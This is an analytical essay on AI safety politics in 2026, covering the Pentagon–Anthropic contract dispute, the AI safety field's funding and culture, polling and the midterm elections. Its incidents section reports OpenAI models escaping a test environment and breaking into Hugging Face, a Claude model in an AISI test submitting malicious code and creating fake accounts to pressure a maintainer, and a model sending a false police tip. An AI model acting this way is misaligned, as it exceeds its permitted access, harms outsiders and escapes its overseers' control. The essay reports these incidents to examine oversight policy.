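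The ban on autonomous warfare is partly a safety measure, since a model that mistakes a civilian for a soldier could kill that person before anyone can intervene. Mass surveillance can violate people's rights even when the software works perfectly, so the ban on it is mainly a matter of ethics and civil liberties.

Both bans conflicted with Hegseth's January strategy, in which he called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

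Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk, as MeriTalk reported. The government normally uses this label to exclude suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage its systems. Hegseth formalised the decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

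Part of the Pentagon's case is that, in a democracy, voters elect a president and Congress passes laws on war and surveillance, so a private company should not add limits of its own. The department also feared that a supplier with strong views about a mission might interfere with it. Anthropic did not dispute that the Pentagon could buy AI from someone else, but argued that the government was punishing it for refusing a contract term and for publicly criticising the Pentagon's views.

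The government had used two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the government's ban |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the Pentagon's other designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Permanently blocked the measures before it |
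| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The government's measures went well beyond the disputed contract. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they included telling military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin struck down that instruction and the order to other agencies, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

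The appeals court in Washington considered a narrower power under a 2018 law on government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is a fair concern about any supplier that can update its product remotely. But Anthropic had written its limits into a contract, where the Pentagon could read them, and a company planning sabotage would have had more reason to accept the contract and keep quiet.

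On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

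For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other business. Removing the models took longer than the planned 180 days, which ended on 2 September. More than a week later, the Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The government still deals with Anthropic in other ways. Four days after the appeals court ruled against the company, Trump signed the White House Accord with it and five others.

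The courts have ruled on how the government may treat a supplier, but not on whether Claude, or any similar model, is reliable enough to control a weapon. The armed forces could be better placed than an AI company to judge that, because they know the mission and bear some of the consequences. The US Navy's submarine programme works this way. But a department that insists on making this judgement alone needs strong independent testers, and Hegseth had cut the number of testers at the Pentagon by half.

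The dispute also shows the limits of one company's caution. Anthropic kept its own product out of two uses that worried it, but it could not stop the Pentagon from looking for a rival's model to do the same work. The Pentagon was already planning to use xAI's model Grok on classified networks. Refusing also hurt Anthropic considerably, and other suppliers have seen this.

### Did the arms race lower the standard?

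In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued that talk of an arms race was weakening military safety. They find this ironic because the United States developed its methods for measuring technological risk during a real arms race. Chauncey Starr, the engineer who wanted society to decide which risks to accept, had worked on the atomic bomb. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which is comparable to the risks of ordinary life, and a target far below that.

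One argument is that the AI industry sets its own limits on risk because there are no agreed ones. Industry leaders say the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China. They also use terms from engineering and defence, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", for weaker checks that do not measure a system against any fixed level of risk. On this argument, officials can then buy a system that sounds safe but would fail the older standards. If it breaks down or an enemy hacks it, the United States ends up weaker than if it had waited.

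Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how supporters of speed add up harm. Starr distinguished between counting a society's total losses and giving extra weight to heavy losses for one person. On the first view, disabling one person for a year is no worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, while on the second it is much worse. He thought that autocracies and armed forces relied too heavily on the first view, and that democracies used both. The calculation about the base under drone attack follows the first view. It also leaves out anyone living nearby whom the system might hit by mistake, and who has no say in whether the base uses it.

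Hegseth's strategy, published the following year, is good evidence for part of this argument. He explicitly accepted "imperfect alignment" in exchange for speed, but did not say how imperfect a system could be before the department should reject it. Without such a limit, a tester who finds that a model misidentifies one target in 200 cannot tell whether the model has failed.

The dispute with Anthropic is harder to square with the argument of Khlaaf and Myers West, who put much of the blame on AI companies and on organisations that promote "AI safety". In 2026, Anthropic, the company best known for AI safety, tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons, and the government tried to drive it out of the defence market. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for military customers, as their argument would lead us to expect, but the pressure to remove the last limits came from the government.

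This account of the past may also be too favourable. Older military systems had formal standards that AI lacks, but the armed forces still resisted some safety devices on nuclear weapons for years.

Supporters of speed reply that these concerns will not matter if China fields military AI first. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and its armed forces have since displayed a range of uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines. In his June memorandum, Trump stated that competitors were using AI and autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He gave no evidence, but it is hard to doubt that rivals are building military AI and autonomous systems.

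It does not follow that the United States should test less. If Chinese systems work well, American delay is harmful, which is a good reason to pay for more testers so that tests finish sooner. The United States would gain little by copying China if China is rushing unreliable systems into service. Khlaaf and Myers West are probably too quick to dismiss the harm of delay, since they say little about troops who need a defence now. But that harm is a much better reason for faster tests and temporary waivers than for cutting the testing office.

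Britain worries about the same rivals but has made different choices, at least on paper. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence published a strategy that called for adopting AI quickly, together with a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry did not rule out AI in weapons, but said in the policy that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need human involvement "appropriate" to the context, a term as vague here as it is in the American directive.

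In November 2024, the ministry added JSP 936, a set of binding instructions for its staff. Project teams must consider safety and ethical risks throughout a system's life, and the main parts of the ministry must each name a senior officer responsible for them. The ministry's ethics panel includes outsiders but can only advise. Like the Pentagon, the ministry therefore judges its own AI, and no one can tell from a written policy how often its staff have delayed a system. Britain also has fewer AI weapons to delay, so it has probably given up less by being cautious.

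## How did its marginal position shape the AI safety field?

Forty years after Norbert Wiener warned about machines that pursue the wrong goal, researchers who wanted to work on the problem still had almost nowhere to apply. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer without a university post, founded a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment, a deadlier version of Wiener's bottle factory, in which a machine told to produce paperclips destroys humanity to get more material.

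David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Many people interested in the subject met on LessWrong, a web forum where they could post an idea and get detailed replies without waiting for peer review.

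Universities were slow to take up AI safety. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 was a landmark, and several thousand AI researchers signed the principles from another conference, held at Asilomar in 2017. Between the two, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for safety research at Berkeley. In 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, by Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, still described a "nascent research community" with no conference of its own.

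### A few donors

Most funding for AI safety work outside companies has come from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Some of its members are longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live in the distant future and therefore to preventing human extinction.

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving entered the field in 2015, when very few philanthropists took the risks seriously. In 2019, it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. MATS now trains several groups a year, each of around 100 people, and admits 4–7% of applicants.

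Coefficient's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total was almost 16 times CAISSI's annual budget but less than a sixth of what Coefficient gave to all causes that year. Other donors work on a much smaller scale. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists a fund started in 2017 that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000.

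In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried became another major donor to the field through his FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt later that year, and the field lost one of its few donors.

### How a small community gained influence

Bankman-Fried's money prompted Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, to study the people receiving it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper identifies four activities that hold the community together and spread its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

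They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. By then, the community has influenced major decisions in her career and private life.

Grants also attracted people who did not share the community's beliefs. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching and treated it like any other grant. In the same discussion, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spent $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. According to the McCoy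 Family Center for Ethics in Society, Ahmed argued at a Stanford workshop that the community's overlapping ideas had made its field-building "enviably effective".

None of this is improper in itself; environmental groups also recruit students and pay for policy staff. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the AI safety community had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, and was using such institutions as intended. She is concerned that members build quickly on each other's work, often without peer review, and that their claims then spread into the media and government with little accountability.

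Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations openly. This was a small pilot with one person reading the papers, but it suggests that such checks are uncommon.

Close personal ties may make the problem worse. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reports that funders, testers and company researchers often share homes, relationships and office buildings. These ties make it easy to exchange information but hard to know whether people agree because of the evidence. However, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to the community's standard views than expected.

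### Testing models more than people

Safety researchers study AI models far more often than they study the people who use them. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. They found 2,182 papers on safety, which they defined narrowly as preventing misuse, misalignment and catastrophe, and 4,226 on ethics. Many papers used more than one kind of method or evidence:

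| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why research with human participants is so rare. Researchers across disciplines agreed that such work was valuable, but they lacked time, money and access to participants. Many also described tensions with their mentors or institutions. Technical researchers tended to value such work less than others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines.

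Bo's group recruited mainly through one conference, and 91% of those surveyed were in North America or Europe. People who agreed to an interview were also probably already interested in this kind of research, so the interviews may understate resistance to it.

The gap matters because automated tests can miss part of the harm. They can count how often a chatbot gives false medical advice, but researchers need to study patients to find out whether they follow it. Bo and colleagues point to a precedent in explainable AI. Researchers built tools to explain a system's decisions, assuming that explanations would help people work with it. Later experiments found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions.

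### Two networks

Safety and ethics researchers also seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across the 6,442 conference papers they studied, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two fields. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose from 83.1% to 89.7%. The two fields could therefore lose much of their contact if a few people changed jobs.

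Roytburg and Miller found much stronger clustering than they got by shuffling the labels at random, so the divide is real. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields across their work. Many researchers evidently cross the boundary at some point, even if not often.

Dean and colleagues describe how research on fairness gained momentum from evidence of bias in systems already in use, such as software that informed decisions about pretrial detention. AI safety research grew more from fears about what future systems might do. Some engineers find ethics researchers' calls for "justice" too vague to build into a system.

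The separation between AI ethics and AI safety research can waste effort. Ethics researchers who study "transparency" and safety researchers who study "interpretability" are both trying to make AI systems less opaque. Yet only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found appeared at the three ethics conferences they covered, so each field can easily miss what the other has learned.

### Dependence on AI companies

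In the early 2010s, DeepMind offered people interested in alignment more resources and research time than universities could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had still had room for research without a commercial use. But from around 2022, as the companies turned to selling products, they tightened control over what staff could publish.

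One former employee described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start. This is a single anonymous account, but outsiders could not detect this kind of influence, because nobody can count papers that researchers decided not to write.

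Non-profits give researchers more freedom, but they often draw on the same people. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and Coefficient reports that former MATS fellows make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and at government institutes. These ties help outside testers understand the models, but also mean they may be judging the work of former colleagues or future employers.

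Funding for outside scrutiny may soon depend on AI companies too. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in after its models broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. In September, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicted that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

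Anthropic went public in November. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, so AI safety will probably get some of this money.

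Such gifts could make safety groups richer and bolder, and donors do not necessarily interfere with the research they fund. But even if no donor mentioned it, a group's staff would know that publishing a finding that took 10% off Anthropic's share price would also reduce the value of the founders' pledge by $11.2 billion. That is about 71 times what Coefficient spent on technical safety research in 2025.

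### Whose harm counts?

Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety reflects the interests of a narrow group and ignores harm to Black people. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats a white, middle-class man as the standard human being. On this view, researchers who set out to save "humanity" might notice only the disasters that would affect such men.

Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in their abstracts and none named Black communities. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 77 named Black communities. At that rate, about 40 of the safety papers would have done so.

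This result depends partly on definitions. Silva and Oduro told their model to class most work on social bias as ethics, which they acknowledge decided some of the outcome in advance. They therefore also looked at how abstracts described racial harm, regardless of a paper's class. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in safety terms. Some of the others had found that filters for toxic language, or alignment training, harmed speakers of African American English. Those papers are the most convincing part of their case, because a safety measure that harms some of its users has failed at its purpose.

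They also connect the omission to the field's intellectual roots, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace to eugenics. Counting abstracts cannot test that claim, since researchers might leave out race either because they never considered it or because they agree with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute that other issues won't matter if everyone is extinct. Tegmark's argument is a reason to work on preventing extinction, but it does not justify ignoring the side effects of a filter that people already use.

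AI safety is also much larger than the community Ahmed studied. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the dangers in the 383 papers they reviewed into eight types, including attacks on models, poor monitoring, unsafe trial-and-error learning and conditions that change after training. A researcher can work on any of these without holding a view about extinction. The review is a good answer to people who think safety research is only about the end of the world, but a weaker one to Silva and Oduro, because most of these types describe how a system fails without specifying whom the failure hurts.

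The founders' defenders can add that outsiders took up the subject because established institutions would not. Universities and governments were free to study loss of control in 2005, and it would be unfair to blame the few people who did for their small number. But their isolation then is a poor excuse for keeping newcomers out now. Even researchers who work on alignment professionally must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong.

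### Marginality or choice?

If the field's marginal position caused these traits, they should fade as it becomes respectable. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Yet the share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people or social groups barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25, even though the field grew very fast in the later period.

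Ethics researchers also complain of too little investment, but they studied people about ten times as often as safety researchers did. So a shortage of money cannot fully explain why safety researchers concentrate on models. Their interests and training probably matter more. Ahmed found that members of the safety community tended to come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and they passed on their interests through shared reading, training and grants. Most safety papers also appear at machine learning conferences, where work has long been judged by test scores.

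Marginality better explains the field's separate institutions. People who could not get university posts or public grants had to find private donors and publish for each other. Some have kept doing so by choice. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave several reasons for avoiding the main conferences, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others expect powerful AI within a few years and do not want to spend months on a paper.

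Safety researchers probably depend on AI companies mostly because of a lack of public money. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, which has also led many academics with no particular interest in safety to move to companies. The founders' beliefs contributed too. Torres, a former member of the movement, points out that similar ideas inspired people to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But if governments had offered safety researchers computing power and access to models, fewer would have needed to work for the companies or rely on donors who own shares in them.

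## How have the public and politics responded?

Long neglect of AI safety may help explain why so many people now distrust AI. When no independent body examines AI systems, the public learns of failures late and mostly from the companies responsible. Legislators lack early evidence too, so they tend to write rules after an incident. AI systems also have no trusted safety ratings like those from car crash tests, so doubts about one product spread to the whole technology.

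People also oppose AI for reasons that have little to do with safety, including fear for their jobs, rising electricity bills and dislike of large companies. In 2026, a series of incidents and an American election gave some evidence of how much each reason mattered.

### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. When the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast".

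*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with roughly half for innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. But respondents could call every goal important, so these figures do not show which goals they would give up for others.

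Gallup surveyed just over 3,000 American adults in spring 2025. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025) reported that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for the rules might have been lower if Gallup had named a specific loss, such as a new medicine arriving a year later.

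Americans are much less sure who should write the rules. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry. This fits the idea that the public lacks a referee it trusts. However, "independent experts" is an easy answer to give, because it doesn't name a real body whose leader, budget or past mistakes people could object to.

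Small differences in how polls are designed can change their results considerably. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters in another September poll thought AI was moving too fast, 14 percentage points fewer than in the AP-NORC survey. Some of the gap may come from polling voters instead of all adults, and some from the question wording and answer options.

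Polls differed even more after the midterm elections in November. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in its exit polls. Both figures can be right, because someone who votes mainly on grocery prices may also care a great deal about a data centre planned near their house. A campaigner can make AI look irrelevant or decisive by quoting only one of these figures.

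Worry also varies between countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), based on surveys in 25 countries, found that about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but only 16% in South Korea were. Pew also found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. Italians were as worried as Americans even though the EU had passed a binding AI law. Passing a law is evidently not enough to reassure people, though most of this law's duties had not yet begun to apply.

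### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had already gone to the police, but did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The immediate damage was limited, but observers called the incident the first real case of AI escaping its makers' control.

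Others thought this description too dramatic. "It's not gone rogue," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thought the system had done what OpenAI asked and found a way to cheat. That correction is fair but not very comforting, because Wiener's bottle factory also did what its owner had asked.

UK AISI had a similar failure the same month. During one of its tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that no harm had resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often.

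In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

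These cases largely support the claim that people learn of failures late and from those responsible for them. Hugging Face is a partial exception because the victim spoke first, but it still had to wait for OpenAI to explain what had happened. An outside inspector might not have found out sooner, since Anthropic itself took weeks to notice the false tip. A legal duty to report such incidents would have helped only after somebody had detected them.

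AI rules have only sometimes followed incidents. President Biden required companies to report on their models in 2023, before any comparable incident, and President Trump set up voluntary reviews in June 2026, after the alarm over Mythos Preview. The White House Accord, however, followed the summer's disclosures. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were already complaining in August about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

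### Calls to slow down

Some of the first demands for a slowdown came from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signatories, who included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, said that "intense competitive pressure" discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate pause.

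Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", and for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules. The essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety, according to the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei. It took nine hours for the four biggest developers to take the same position, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

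Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Many people who wanted stricter rules were suspicious of the executives too. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future warned against trusting "these self-interested billionaires" but accepted that their technology was dangerous. This leaves the public in an awkward position, because the people with the best access to the evidence also have billions of dollars at stake. Anthropic, for example, sold shares to the public two months after Amodei's essay. An independent body with the same access could have said whether he was exaggerating.

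On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Antitrust law prohibits rivals from agreeing to give customers less for their money, and someone who pays every month for the newest model loses something if all the companies hold it back.

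A joint delay might also protect people who are not customers, but American courts give little weight to such benefits. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a public safety defence from a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. Public statements are not necessarily an agreement, so the subscribers may well lose. Even so, the risk of a lawsuit gives companies another reason not to coordinate.

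Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to produce, but it would not prevent private lawsuits like this one.

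The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had meanwhile begun its own inquiry. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

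Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel companies to hand over evidence. It is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which suits a case where a company advertised safeguards it did not have. That power is less suited to a company that honestly describes weak safeguards, and the agency has no standard for how safe a model should be.

### Campaigns and the midterm elections

Opposition to the AI industry brought together people who agree on little else. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, had support from trade unions, Christian leaders, progressive Democrats and AI safety groups. In September, a former Anthropic researcher, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon planned a joint event, according to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026).

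Team Human's *#TeamHuman* took the issue to a much younger audience. Its supporters are online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, though many people will have subscribed to several of them. The campaign calls for a global slowdown in AI development through international agreements, with controls on specialised chips and a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

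Team Human cites a poll in which 68% supported a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that in October just over half of voters opposed companies building such systems. Few voters can have a settled view on a technology nobody has built, so their answers probably depend heavily on how pollsters describe it.

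In the election campaign, candidates talked mostly about data centres and the power of technology companies. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements on holding technology companies to account. Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The most common themes were living costs and corruption in Washington, though some candidates warned about the dangers of AI.

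Tech Oversight, which campaigns for stricter rules, argues that so many candidates would not have spent money on this message without testing it first. The spending is good evidence that the message polled well, but not that it changed many votes. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that some Democrats were still testing the message's power in the final week, when they bought $4 million of advertising in four House races.

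In the midterms, Democrats won control of Congress. They also won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, approving 27 measures against them and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions.

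It is harder to tell whether AI decided any of the national races. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated were boosters. This does not show that supporting AI lost them their seats, because boosters may have been just as common among the Republicans who kept theirs.

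The same problem affects the results of the industry's super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), including the South Carolina senator whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". But it was a bad year for Republicans generally, and about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, according to *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (PBS News, 2026). The super PACs' money evidently could not save these candidates, but the results don't show that it harmed them.

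### Did safety gain rank or only visibility?

The incidents made AI safety far more visible, but they had much less effect on the four marks of a core priority. Public funding hardly changed. In November, four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, CAISSI still had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. ABC News reported that Trump did set up a Super Intelligence Force and ask his science advisers for a report on the risks, but the report may just take the place of a decision.

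Companies used their authority to stop work a little more often. OpenAI paused some of its training twice, but it decided for itself when to resume, and no official gained the power to block a release. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may also have made other staff more cautious about speaking to outsiders.

Independent checking improved most. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's, and that the company could not veto their reports. OpenAI followed with agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These gains came within months of the incidents, but they depend on contracts the companies chose to sign, and the companies still decide when to release a model.

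It may be too early to expect more. Governments set budgets at least a year in advance, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Senators also have a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models, so they could act quickly if they wanted to. If that bill is still stalled at the end of 2027 and CAISI's budget is still $10 million, it will be hard to argue that the incidents made safety a higher priority in Washington.

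### Awakening, passing alarm or panic

In 2026, employees, executives, unions, churches and voters in both parties all asked for more caution, a breadth of support that Wiener and Michie never achieved. This gives some reason for optimism, but the coalition's members agree much more on their complaint than on a remedy. Of three creators who explained why they had joined Team Human, one mentioned the July break-in, one the environment and one misinformation. If Congress offered $100 million for testing dangerous models, the money would address only the first creator's concern.

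A more pessimistic view is that public attention will fade unless it leads to a lasting institution. Americans were shocked when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the funding that followed outlasted the shock. Congress passed a major education act in less than a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. Nothing comparable has followed the incidents of 2026. Sputnik is also an uncomfortable precedent for people who want caution, because the alarm made the United States race harder. Trump's argument about China could make the next AI incident another reason to race.

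Others fear that alarm will produce bad rules, and the data centre votes give them some support. A town that blocks a data centre loses the tax revenue without making any model safer, because the company can build elsewhere. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event Mills reported on that some regions want this investment and that a national ban would be a mistake. But this is a weak criticism of safety policy, because most of these voters were concerned about water, electricity bills and their surroundings, and a local vote is a sensible way to address those concerns.

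### How much of the backlash did neglect cause?

Much of the opposition came before the summer's incidents. In December 2025, 60% of Americans already wanted more regulation of AI, according to Navigator Research. By October 2026 the figure was 66%, a rise of only six points over a period that included the break-in at Hugging Face and the executives' warnings. In May, a Gallup survey cited by Newsweek had found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

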